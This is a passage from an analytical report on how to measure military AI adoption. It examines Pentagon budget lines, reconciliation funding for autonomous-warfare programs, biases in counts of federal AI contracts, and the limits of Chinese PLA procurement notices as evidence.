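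The Pentagon has struggled with the first of these steps even for office work. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing and only for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). This timeline does not fit well with Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models, which he called a "primary procurement criterion". But the first version from a new supplier probably takes longest to approve, so the next update will be a fairer test of the deadline.

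Access also does not guarantee skilled use. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) gives a figure for power users that is about a quarter of the weekly total. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with an AI model at home would take four hours on government systems, mainly because GenAI.mil could not connect to the official's inbox or other software. One person's estimate proves little about three million staff, but if it is roughly right, that official was twelve times more productive at home with a paid subscription than at work, despite a $1 trillion defence budget.

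### Whether adoption is the real bottleneck

If these problems are typical, armies will differ mostly in how well they use AI, not in which models they can get. Lewis made a version of this argument for CEPA, complaining that discussions of AI often skip the many steps between the technology and national power. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army's research laboratory, similarly argued in the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) that surprise usually comes more from when and how somebody deploys a technology than from the technology itself. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael has also said the Pentagon has historically deployed too little AI.

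Ukraine is probably the best example. Chatham House cites several reports that Ukrainian AI and drone systems routinely outperform those of Western companies, although Ukraine has much less money. Its advantage comes from testing systems in battle and changing them quickly. If integration and practice matter this much, tenders for integration, training contracts and permanent units are evidence of who is ahead. Since both the PLA and the Pentagon can get good models, an analyst might learn more from these modest contracts than from benchmark scores.

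This argument supports studying adoption more than studying purchases. Some adoption never produces a contract. Another official told Vincent that staff could not bring a document into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. That order cost nothing, and it may have changed the team's work more than a new licence would have.

The opposing argument is that a sudden gain in what models can do would reach users before any purchasing record showed it. Suppose that on 1 March a company releases a model that is far better than its predecessor at finding weaknesses in computer networks. If the Pentagon meets Hegseth's deadline, its forces will have the model by 31 March. If a command places a new order that day, the order will appear in public contract data around the end of June, when the company might already have released something better. If an existing licence covers the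 update, no order will appear.

A capable enough model could also remove much of the bottleneck. AI can increasingly write the code that connects two systems, clean up data and teach people to use a tool. Some uses barely need adoption. A small cyber unit could exploit a much better model without retraining an army or publishing a manual, just as Stuxnet was in use before US Cyber Command existed. Chatham House leaves artificial general intelligence out of its analysis as hypothetical and at least several years away. That may be reasonable in a paper that looks only twelve months ahead, but it excludes the case in which purchasing records would be least useful.

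Getting approval and building equipment would still take time. A model might write the connecting software in an afternoon, but a security office might then take months to approve it, and the model cannot fly drones that have not been built. Governments can speed up approval, though. Hegseth's strategy created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and it states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users want.

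The adoption argument seems stronger for ordinary forces, where thousands of people have to change how they work. The opposing argument is stronger for cyber operations and for any government project to build the most advanced AI. Analysts can track which argument fits better by watching how quickly armed forces can replace one model with another. The Pentagon had strong reasons to hurry when it dropped Anthropic, but moving its classified systems still took months. If later replacements take days, an analyst should give purchasing records much less weight.

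## Reading the United States defence budget for AI

The American defence budget lists separate sums for individual projects, so it is an obvious place to look for a build-up in military AI. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which leads its push for drones and other autonomous systems. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million that DefenseScoop (2026) reported the group had received the year before. But most of the money would pay for things other than AI, and nearly all of it depended on a special bill that Congress had not passed by 19 November.

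### From the request to the money spent

The Pentagon's budget request comes with tables. The P-1 lists what it wants to buy, the R-1 lists research and development, and the O-1 covers operations and maintenance. Justification books explain what the money in each line is for. In 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline on 3 April, and the Pentagon followed with line-by-line figures on 21 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The service tracks selected programs through the budget process, which saves an analyst a lot of arithmetic, but its report leaves out operating accounts and classified money.

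Searching these documents for "artificial intelligence" returns some items that may not fund AI and misses others that do. One of the hits in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) is a $1 billion investment fund that might invest in AI hardware, but might equally invest in critical minerals, energy or overseas bases. A search for the DAWG's full name would miss the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its draft bill, because the committee calls it the Defense Autonomous *Working* Group. It is safer to search for several terms, such as "autonomy", "machine learning" and the names of known projects, and then read the description of each hit.

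The next step is to find the same line in earlier and later years. Research lines have a title and a number, and the number is usually better for tracing them. Its final letters show which organization holds the money. One F-35 fighter development program, for example, appears as 0604840M for the Marine Corps, 0604840N for the Navy and 0604840F for the Air Force, so an analyst who found only one of them would miss a large part of the program. If a line disappears, the analyst should check whether the work ended or moved elsewhere before recording a cut.

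For each year, the analyst should keep separate columns for the money requested, authorized, appropriated, obligated and paid out. Authorization causes the most confusion. An authorization bill approves programs and recommends amounts but generally provides no money, which must come from an appropriation or, less often, a reconciliation law. In July 2026 the House passed its annual defence authorization bill by 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). That headline and the headline of another report on the vote, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars* (McDaniel, 2026), are misleading because they call the authorization bill a spending or funding bill.

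Even then, the government may take a long time to commit the money. In 2025 Congress gave the military about $152 billion through reconciliation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains that the government had obligated only half of the money in that law almost a year later. If the defence share moved at the same pace, about $76 billion of it had not been obligated. An analyst who dated the build-up from the law's passage would have put much of it at least a year too early. The figures in the final column should also be read with some caution, since the Pentagon has just failed its ninth audit.

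### A 240-fold rise or a fourfold one

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a procedure called *reconciliation* lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority, so a party with a narrow majority can pass them alone. The Pentagon split its 2027 request between $1.1 trillion in the ordinary, or *base*, budget and $350 billion that it hoped to get through reconciliation. Its request for the DAWG was $1 billion in the base budget and $53.6 billion through reconciliation.

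The group's funding would rise about 240-fold with both parts, or 4.4-fold with the base request alone. The higher figure also compares a single year's funding with a sum that includes $53.6 billion the Pentagon describes as a multi-year investment. If the group spent that $53.6 billion evenly over four years, it would have $13.4 billion plus the $1 billion base in the first year, or about 64 times its 2026 funding.

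The reconciliation request had a successful precedent. The Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* shows that the Pentagon had asked for $113.3 billion in this way a year earlier, and Congress provided more than that. By late 2026, though, a repeat looked unlikely. The House had passed a budget blueprint, the first step towards a reconciliation bill, but McDaniel's report describes it as a way to fund the war with Iran and parts of President Trump's election overhaul. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* reports that Senate majority leader John Thune said on 18 November that it was an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes for a large defence package. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman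 of the House Armed Services Committee, saying that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", and that any smaller one would have to deal with the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Drones could easily get little or nothing from such a bill.

The table shows how far the DAWG's money had got by 19 November.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Base budget | Reconciliation |
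|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request | April | $1 billion | $53.6 billion |
| Senate Armed Services Committee's authorization bill | June | $1 billion | – |
| House Appropriations Committee's bill | June | $1 billion | – |
| Authorization bill passed by the House | July | $1 billion | – |
| Senate appropriators' draft | November | Probably $4 billion | – |
| Appropriation for the full year | None yet | – | – |

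The Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their draft of the base budget. That included an "additional" $3 billion for the DAWG, which probably brings the total to $4 billion with the original request. If so, the group's funding would rise about 18-fold. The draft would spread the extra money across the armed services, so an analyst who watched only the DAWG's own line might miss it. The draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), is a very early committee print, dated 15 November, which members had yet to debate and amend.

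Meanwhile, the government was running on a stopgap law that lasts until 11 December (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*). Stopgaps usually fund programs at about the previous year's rate, which would give the DAWG roughly $45 million for the 72 days from 1 October ($225.9 million × 72/365 = $44.6 million). Stopgaps do not extend reconciliation money.

The same uncertainty affects the total budget. Including reconciliation funds, the Pentagon's request was 44 percent above the $1.01 trillion enacted for 2026, but the increase was about 9 percent without them, before adjusting for inflation. Wallace's threshold is 10 percent, so an analyst who used the request would get a different result from one who waited for the law.

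### What the choice of bill shows about priorities

The base budget has a limit, so giving a project more money there usually means taking it from something else. The Pentagon put 98 percent of the DAWG's money in a separate bill that did not require this trade-off. By the standard of costly signals, the $1 billion in the base budget is better evidence of commitment than the $53.6 billion in the bill.

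This inference has limits, because the Pentagon also put $43.4 billion for new long-term munitions contracts in the reconciliation request, and it clearly wanted munitions after months of war with Iran. It may have expected the bill to pass. Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, said the department used reconciliation for one-time increases and to have more freedom over when to commit the money.

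The Pentagon's behaviour if the reconciliation bill fails would be more informative. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that without the money the department would consider giving up some "exquisite weapons and systems" to protect low-cost autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Michael was trying to persuade Congress to pass the bill at the time, so the remark is weak evidence by itself. A 2028 base request that cut a fighter or a ship to fund the DAWG would be much stronger evidence of commitment than anything in the 2027 request.

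So far, Congress has given up more for munitions than for anything else. Senate appropriators propose paying for several ships in instalments, partly to free money for munitions contracts. Their summary lists $47.2 billion for munitions and $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences.

### Separating drones from AI

The Pentagon grouped the $53.6 billion with three other requests under the heading "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The four requests total $102.5 billion, all of it sought through reconciliation. The overview gives enough detail to sort the money by what it would buy.

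| Request | Amount | What it would mainly buy |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and other uncrewed vehicles | $16.9 billion | Vehicles for air, sea and land |
| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion | Interceptors and protection for more than 250 sites |
| Logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased sites, containers and transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software and controls that let machines work together |
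| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Staff, training and exercises |
| AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Government-owned computing centres and portable computers |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| AI pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | Tools for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

The first five rows make up the DAWG's $53.6 billion. Only one of them, about 8 percent of the total, is mainly for software that makes machines autonomous. Some of the drones will have AI on board, so AI's real share is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from these figures. A headline calling the whole request AI spending would still be very misleading.

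But the $4.5 billion for software is about 20 times the DAWG's entire 2026 budget, so the increase would be very large even under a strict definition of AI if the bill passed.

The account can also mislead. DefenseScoop found the $54.6 billion in the Pentagon's research and development document, where it makes up about a sixth of the research money requested. Yet nearly $17 billion of it would buy uncrewed vehicles. An analyst who assumed research money pays only for research would think the vehicles were years from use.

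The $46 billion for infrastructure is the most important number in the table for anyone interested in AI itself. The Pentagon says that commands have been buying graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, in small disconnected batches, and that it wants large shared centres instead, including a "strategic training core". If Congress funded these centres, that would be some evidence of a government push for advanced AI, because a government that only wanted chatbots for its offices could rent most of what it needed. However, the Pentagon could also use the centres to adapt and run companies' models. The Congressional Research Service shows no base money for the Pentagon's "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal" in the request, and none in the House or Senate committee bills it had tracked by September. If reconciliation fails and nobody moves this request into the base budget, as the Senate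 appropriators did with some of the drone money, the largest AI project in the 2027 request will get no funding.

The stated reasons for the drone money draw on recent wars and do not point especially to China. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had seen what cheap drones could do in Ukraine and needed to learn how to use them at the same scale. The Pentagon's overview also cites lessons from recent conflicts. The previous year's overview did list China's "unprecedented military buildup" among the reasons for the whole reconciliation request, but that request covered everything from border security to missile defence. The drone request therefore fits a military copying a successful method from another country's war at least as well as it fits a race with China over AI.

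### Why software is hard to see

Most AI software has no procurement line of its own, unlike tanks and aircraft. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) explains that military commands still pay for most of their planning and decision tools out of operations and maintenance accounts, as they would for any other recurring service. A subscription therefore competes with fuel, repairs and training for the same money.

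Operating lines usually have the name of an organization or a broad activity, not a product. For example, the Pentagon's 2027 reconciliation tables divide one program, for modernizing how the Pentagon buys things, among several accounts. About $109 million is in a research line with a descriptive title, "Acquisition Visibility - Software Pilot Program". Another $1.06 billion is in an operating line titled only "Office of the Secretary of Defense". An AI subscription in a line like that could double in size without changing any title in the budget.

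The rules for tracking money after Congress grants it make this worse. The Pentagon normally has to ask Congress before *reprogramming* large sums, which means moving them from the purpose Congress approved to another one. The Senate Appropriations Committee set the threshold at $15 million in its guidance for fiscal 2026, so a command that moved $12 million from training to software would be below it. The Pentagon must report changes in its procurement and research accounts to Congress every quarter, but changes in operating accounts only once a year. A command could buy a one-year subscription and let it lapse before the next report.

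The Pentagon has a separate category for software, budget activity 8, which includes the $109 million line above. It lets a program pay for development, purchase and upkeep from the same funds, which suits software that changes every month. The category is worth searching, but Lackey notes that it remains a limited pilot. If the Pentagon expanded it, visible software spending could rise sharply even if commands bought nothing new.

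Lackey's other example is the emergency budget request that the White House sent to Congress on 24 June 2026, mostly to pay for the Iran war. The request was for $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for defence. It had no separate line for AI software, although Trump had ordered faster adoption of AI earlier that month. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and discloses that the company would benefit from the funding the article argues for. This is a good reason to be sceptical of the argument that Congress should create a dedicated line, but it matters less for the claim that the request had none, because anyone can check that.

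The missing line does not show that the military was uninterested in AI software, because the request included $17.3 billion for operating costs and commands could use some of that money to renew subscriptions. An unrelated war can still distort the evidence. According to Lackey, the navy was already cutting exercises, flying hours and recruit training because of the cost of operations against Iran. If commands also cancelled AI tools in the summer of 2026, spending on military AI would have fallen for reasons unrelated to China. If they kept the tools and cut flying hours instead, that would be a good sign of how much they valued the tools, but it would probably come out in testimony or interviews before it appeared in a budget table.

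### What a program of record changes

Once the Maven Smart System has its own budget line as a program of record, some of this spending should be easier to find. Commands that had paid for Maven from their own accounts would no longer have to find the money each year. Maven's entry in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan is the most useful part for analysts, because they can check its projections against later budget requests. If the plan shows Maven's funding doubling by 2030 and the next two requests are below that path, the build-up is slower than the Pentagon intended.

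The change will also create a false jump in spending. Suppose that in one year five commands each spend $20 million on Maven from their operating accounts, while a research line with Maven in its name provides another $50 million. The total is $150 million, but an analyst who searches the budget for "Maven" sees only $50 million. The next year the Pentagon puts everything into a new Maven line worth $170 million. Spending appears to have more than tripled when it has risen by 13 percent.

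To correct for this, the analyst has to look for matching falls in the accounts that previously funded the work. This is often possible for research lines but may not be for operating accounts, because a $20 million drop is hard to see in a line worth billions. The analyst may therefore have to give a range. In the example, the analyst could say that spending rose by between nothing and $120 million.

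Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the change in March 2026, a few weeks before the 2027 request came out, and planners settle most of a request long before its release. The 2028 request, due in early 2027, will therefore probably be the first to fully reflect Maven's new status. An analyst should expect the jump then and not treat it as a response to whatever China does in late 2026.

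A separate budget line also makes a program visible to Congress, which can then cut it or delay its funding. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would limit the DAWG's funds, along with the defence secretary's travel budget, until the Pentagon submits reports that earlier laws required.

### Renamed and classified programs

Breaking Defense (2026) describes the DAWG as the replacement for Replicator, the Biden administration's drone initiative. The Pentagon planned to spend about $500 million on Replicator in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025. Compared with that annual figure, the DAWG's $1 billion base request is a doubling, not a fourfold rise. If the planned Autonomous Warfare Command takes over the group's work, its first budget will probably look like new spending even though it continues the DAWG's.

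The new group may also have absorbed work from elsewhere. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon requested more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, three times the 2026 level. That implies about $25 billion in 2026, almost all of it outside the DAWG. If the $74 billion includes the DAWG's $54.6 billion, the amount outside the group would fall by about a fifth in 2027, to about $20 billion, perhaps because existing projects moved into the DAWG. The figures are too rough to prove this, but the rise for the whole category is probably a better measure of the effort than the rise for one line. That threefold rise is still very large, and it also depends on reconciliation.

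The same money can also appear under two names. The Pentagon's overview lists the $53.6 billion as "Drone Dominance", while the Congressional Research Service lists it under the DAWG. Adding the two would count the money twice, for a total of $107 billion. The roughly $50 billion that Hegseth sought in October is probably the same money too. Oliverio described it as separate from the 2027 budget request, probably because it was not in the base budget.

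The figures for AI infrastructure are harder to reconcile. The Pentagon's overview lists $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", while the Congressional Research Service (CRS) lists $29.5 billion for the "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". These may well be the same project, since the CRS figure leaves out operating money, which could explain part of the $16.5 billion gap. It can't explain all of it, because the Pentagon's entire defence-wide operating request through reconciliation was $16 billion, some of it for other purposes. Until someone can match the line numbers, an analyst should record both figures without adding them.

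The Pentagon publishes some classified AI spending with a title and an amount but no description, as with the $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence. An analyst can count that money as AI but can't tell whether it would pay for software, weapons or computers. Other classified projects fall under a single sum for classified programs or under the intelligence budget, which probably includes the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's share of Maven. The unclassified AI total is therefore too low by an unknown amount.

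A constant amount of hidden spending would not affect estimates of growth in dollars very much, but projects that move between the classified and public budgets can distort them. If the Pentagon declassified a $3 billion AI project in 2028, visible spending would rise by $3 billion with no change in effort. If it classified one, an acceleration could look like a cut. Analysts can keep a separate list of budget lines that appear at full size or disappear without explanation, and calculate the trend with and without them. If American AI spending accelerates only when those lines are included, the budget is not good evidence of a build-up.

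## Counting AI contracts in the United States

Broad operating lines in the budget hide much of the Pentagon's spending on AI software, but the government still has to sign contracts for it. Contract records usually list the buyer, the seller, a short description of the work, the money obligated so far and the ceiling. An analyst can search these records for AI and add up the results by date. Denford and colleagues did this in a May 2026 study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Obligations in their series rose from $261 million to $675 million and then to $7.2 billion. Ceilings rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion and then to $91.8 billion, and defence accounted for 98.9 percent of the last figure. Some of the apparent speed of this military build-up comes from how the study counts.

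### Comparing periods of equal length

The study groups contracts into three batches by the date they took effect, and the batches cover very different lengths of time.

| Contracts that took effect | Months | Contracts | Obligations | Ceilings | Obligations per month | Obligations as a share of ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 – January 2022 | About 63 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | $4 million | 74% |
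| January 2022 – September 2023 | About 20 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | $34 million | 15% |
| September 2023 – March 2026 | About 30 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | $240 million | 8% |

Obligations per month rose about eightfold between the first two batches and about sevenfold between the last two. Growth still sped up, because the midpoints of the first two batches are about three and a half years apart and those of the last two only about two. This implies growth of roughly 80 percent a year at first and 155 percent later. The raw totals rose 2.6-fold and then almost 11-fold, which suggests a more sudden acceleration.

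An analyst with the individual records can avoid batches and add up the money by the month the government obligated it. A contract signed in 2023 may receive most of its money in 2025, and dating all of it to 2023 would put the build-up too early. Pentagon obligations take about three months to appear in public data, so the last three months of the series will look too low.

### A total smaller than one of its parts

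The study lists 489 contracts for 2024 but 657 for the Defense Department alone that year. The 657 probably covers the first two batches together. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) gives a total of 961 contracts for 2024, which equals 472 plus 489.

If the dollar figures are also cumulative, the second batch added only $414 million in new obligations ($675 million − $261 million). *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), where the data first appeared, provides some support for this. It lists $383 million of obligations on new contracts in two industry categories that, according to the 2026 study, account for 98 percent of federal AI spending. That is much closer to $414 million than to $675 million. The 2024 paper also gives the period of the second batch as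 the year to August 2023, not 20 months.

| | Second batch covers 20 months | Second batch covers 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| $675 million is all new | 7-fold rise | 4-fold rise |
| Only $414 million is new | 12-fold rise | 7-fold rise |

Sevenfold is therefore a reasonable central estimate of the latest rise, but it could be anywhere from four to twelve.

The starting point is also uncertain. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, the first article in the series, reported more than $1 billion of spending in a single industry category over five years, but the later studies give $219 million of obligations for that category. If the first figure is more accurate, monthly obligations at most roughly doubled between the first two batches, instead of rising eightfold.

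People can also introduce errors when they repeat the numbers. The June 2026 article says that obligations rose from $355 million to $7.2 billion, but $355 million was the ceiling in the first batch. Anyone who relied on that sentence would report a twentyfold rise in obligations.

### Why ceilings grew so much faster

The first jump in ceilings came mostly from contracts with no money in them. Larson and colleagues found 226 new contracts with a ceiling of $15 million and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million:

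226 × $15 million + 25 × $30 million = $4.14 billion

These 251 contracts made up 91 percent of the total, and the government had not obligated any money under them. Larson and colleagues suspect that officials had set the ceilings at the largest amount they were allowed to sign for. TIME nevertheless reported that government spending on AI had "exploded", citing the 1,200 percent rise in ceilings. According to the same article, the Pentagon's actual commitments roughly tripled, from $190 million to $557 million.

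A few very large agreements probably matter most in the 2026 batch. Dawson, Denford and Desouza say in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* that established firms such as Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC dominate the total value. The Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir has a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. If the search picked it up, it alone makes up 11 percent of the $91.8 billion total.

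Even the Palantir ceiling may not mean that the Army plans to buy much more. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, note that the contract replaced 75 existing ones. They put Palantir's defence revenue at $903 million in fiscal year 2025. At that rate the Pentagon would take eleven years to spend $10 billion, so the ceiling is consistent with spending staying about the same. Other ceilings have been poor forecasts. The Army's 2018 deal with Microsoft for AI headsets was worth up to $22 billion and never produced an effective prototype. Under a $9 billion cloud computing contract from 2022, the Pentagon had awarded about $1 billion by early 2026.

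Obligations are the better main series. Ceilings are worth keeping in a separate column because they give some idea of what officials think they might want. A ceiling is a stronger signal if agencies place orders under the contract within a year than if they never place any.

Ceilings are also easy to count twice. Each change to a contract adds an entry to the data that may repeat the full ceiling, so adding up the entries for a $200 million contract with three changes could give $800 million. The analyst should keep one ceiling per contract and add up only the new obligations. The analyst should also check for mergers, because the Army's consolidation of 75 Palantir contracts into one lowers the contract count but adds $10 billion to the total of all ceilings ever signed.

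### What a search for "AI" catches

Searching contract descriptions for "AI", as the Brookings study does, can return the wrong companies. In the first batch, the company with the most contracts was AI Solutions, with 69 of the 472. According to a.i. solutions' *Who We Are*, its founder wrote software for calculating spacecraft orbits and set up the company near a NASA centre in 1996. The company with the highest potential contract value was AI Signal Research, which started out analysing vibrations in the Space Shuttle's main engine, according to Huntsville Chamber's *AI Signal Research, Inc*. The company told the Alabama AI Task Force that its AI work consists of helping customers plan for AI and using AI to prepare proposals.

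Both companies are probably in the data because of their names. They may have done some AI work under these contracts, but an analyst would need to read the descriptions before counting it. Removing false matches like these would shrink the first batch most and make the later growth look even faster.

The search also misses many contracts. In a curated set of contracts from the data company Govini, CSET found 806 that explicitly mentioned AI or machine learning, worth $536 million since 2005. CSET thinks this is probably an undercount, because AI may be one part of a larger service or go unmentioned in the description. For example, 827 contracts mentioned Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which includes machine learning tools. Searching for Microsoft as the seller would not find all of them, because other contractors can supply Azure.

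Some contract records omit the price. CSET found that the Pentagon had twice as many contracts with the AI company DataRobot as the Department of Homeland Security did, but that Homeland Security reported seven times as much money. The Pentagon was more likely to leave out the amount, so these figures are weak evidence of which department spent more. An analyst should record a missing amount as unknown rather than zero.

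Analysts can roughly correct for both kinds of error by reading samples of contracts by hand. Suppose a search finds 1,000 contracts, and a random sample suggests that 80 percent of them, or about 800, involve AI. If the search catches 40 percent of the contracts on a separate list of known AI contracts, compiled from news reports and company filings, the true number is about 800 ÷ 0.4 = 2,000. This works only if the known contracts are fairly typical, which they may not be, because journalists write about the biggest ones.

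Analysts have to repeat the correction every year. If officials start writing "AI" in more descriptions and the search now catches 60 percent of real AI contracts, it will find 1,200 of them instead of 800. The series will show 50 percent growth even if the government has signed no more AI contracts than before.

### Old products with a new label

Sellers have reason to call their products AI when buyers want AI. A company that sold "predictive analytics" in 2021 might sell the same software as "AI-enabled decision support" in 2026, and the count would then include the full value of the renewal as new AI spending.

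Trade publications can apply the label even more loosely. *5 Biggest Defense AI Contracts in FY 2025* (Host, 2025) ranks a $20 billion agreement for cybersecurity services first. The buyer is the Treasury, not the military, and the entry mentions AI only where one supplier's president praises its "AI-enabled" products. The ten largest awards supposedly totalled $38.3 billion, so more than half of that amount has little to do with defence AI.

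Sometimes an agency gets AI it did not ask for. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes a federal agency that bought software for tracking building maintenance. The seller added a chatbot, although the agency did not require one. Counting the full price as AI would exaggerate the agency's interest in AI, but leaving the contract out would miss a tool that its staff can now use.

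Analysts can sort each contract into one of four groups: AI is the main purchase, AI is a substantial part, AI is an extra, or the contract mentions AI without any clear AI product. Only the first group should go into the main series, and adding the second gives an upper estimate. Using the same groups for Chinese military notices would make the two countries easier to compare.

For large renewals, the analyst should also compare the contract with the previous one between the same office and seller. If the price and the tasks have barely changed, the new AI label is not evidence of a build-up. If the number of users has tripled or the software now suggests targets, some of the increase is real.

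### Purchases outside the usual contracts

GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, involving 44 contracts and agreements. Some used *other transaction agreements*, which are generally exempt from federal acquisition rules and which the Pentagon can use for research, prototypes and follow-on production. The Pentagon used these agreements for its July 2025 deals with four leading AI companies. The Air Force used a different arrangement, developing a chatbot through a non-profit institute. An analyst who downloads only standard contracts could miss both kinds of deal. GAO has also found that other transaction agreements risk reducing transparency.

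Looking at a single buying route can be just as misleading. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) counted $27 million in unclassified obligations to Palantir in fiscal year 2025 through a simplified process for commercial technology. That was more than any other company received through the process, but only about 3 percent of Palantir's defence revenue that year.

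GAO also found that agencies often buy AI as a service, which makes contract counts harder to interpret. Suppose one command buys software outright for $10 million, and another pays $3 million a year for a similar service under one-year contracts. In the first year, the first command spends more than three times as much. After four years, the service has cost $12 million and appears in the data as four contracts, although each command has had one tool throughout. If the military moves from products to services, the number of contracts may rise without any increase in its capabilities.

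Prices can distort the totals in the same way. A supplier offered the Army AI targeting software for a new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused, but that one licence would have added about 17 percent to the $2.9 billion a year in the Brookings data. A cheaper licence for the same software would have added much less.

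Civilian agencies publish lists of how they use AI, which could help check the contract data, but Brookings warns that agencies compile the lists themselves and are inconsistent about what they include. The Pentagon doesn't have to publish a list, and GAO had to choose its defence cases from a classified list of more than 200 activities. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors. If it passes and the reports become public, an analyst should expect some contracts to appear for the first time and should not count them as new purchases.

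### Other counts show much slower growth

Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) found $5.6 billion in federal AI obligations over three fiscal years, or about $1.9 billion a year. Deltek, which sells market research to contractors, reported that obligations grew only 6 percent from the first year to the last, and 1 percent in defence. Fortune (2024) counted about $670 million in Pentagon AI contracts in the two years after ChatGPT's release, 20 percent more than in 2021 and 2022.

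Timing could explain some of the difference, because both counts end in 2024 and the Brookings data run to March 2026. The starting level matters too. Deltek's yearly figure for 2022–24 is several times what the Brookings search found in its second batch. If Deltek is right about that period, the latest Brookings figure of $2.9 billion a year is only about 50 percent above the 2022–24 level. Deltek and Brookings use different definitions, so this comparison doesn't properly measure growth, but it shows how much of a sevenfold rise could come from a search that missed most AI contracts in the earlier years.

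Following the same companies over time avoids the problem of search terms. Toh and Ayoub found that Palantir's defence revenue typically grew by 54 percent a year between 2016 and 2025, far below the 155 percent a year that the monthly Brookings figures imply. American military purchases of AI software are very probably growing quickly, but I put more weight on the company figures than on the sevenfold rise.

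Orders from senior officials can also raise the number of contracts. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reported on a memo ordering agencies to find uses for Palantir's software. Purchases that follow such a memo reflect the wishes of senior officials more than the needs of each unit.

Civilian agencies are a useful comparison because they buy from many of the same companies but aren't trying to keep up with China's military. In Deltek's figures, their AI obligations grew by 20 percent between fiscal years 2022 and 2024, much faster than the Pentagon's. That fits a commercial boom better than a military race. The 98.9 percent defence share in the Brookings study is a share of contract ceilings, not obligations, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this. If defence obligations have clearly outgrown civilian ones since 2024, under the same search terms,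 that would be better evidence that something specific to the military is driving the increase.

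## Reading Chinese military tenders and awards

China's published defence budget has little detail, so outsiders who want to know what military AI the country is buying usually start with tenders and award notices. The PLA posts many of these, and some are surprisingly frank. In 2023 and 2024 it asked companies for software to recognize submarines by sound, forge videos and track satellites. Much of the published research on these documents comes from CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, which has released two large studies since September 2025. The studies are good evidence of what the PLA wants to try, but much weaker evidence of how much AI it has or how quickly its forces are getting it.

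### What the PLA publishes and why

A single purchase can produce several notices. A PLA unit may announce that it plans to buy something, ask companies for prices, publish a tender and then name the winner. If it chooses a supplier without competition, it may publish a sole-source notice instead.

The PLA publishes procurement notices partly to reduce corruption. In *PLA Procurement Website*, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2005) described a new site where the PLA promised "integrity, fairness and openness" and let visitors lodge complaints. Lewis thought the site was meant less to reassure other countries than to get Chinese soldiers the equipment they needed.

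The PLA also wants to reach suppliers outside the state-owned defence groups. The South China Morning Post reported that the PLA's Equipment Development Department had put more than 2,000 projects online, which analysts saw as part of a plan to give private companies a key role in military supply. Outside suppliers matter especially for AI, which the state groups have struggled to develop. The need to reach them probably also explains why the PLA is so open about sensitive subjects such as cyberattacks, since companies that have never worked with the military cannot bid on projects they don't know about.

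The PLA still withholds a lot of procurement information. In *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 procurement records from April to November 2020 and sorted them by secrecy marking.

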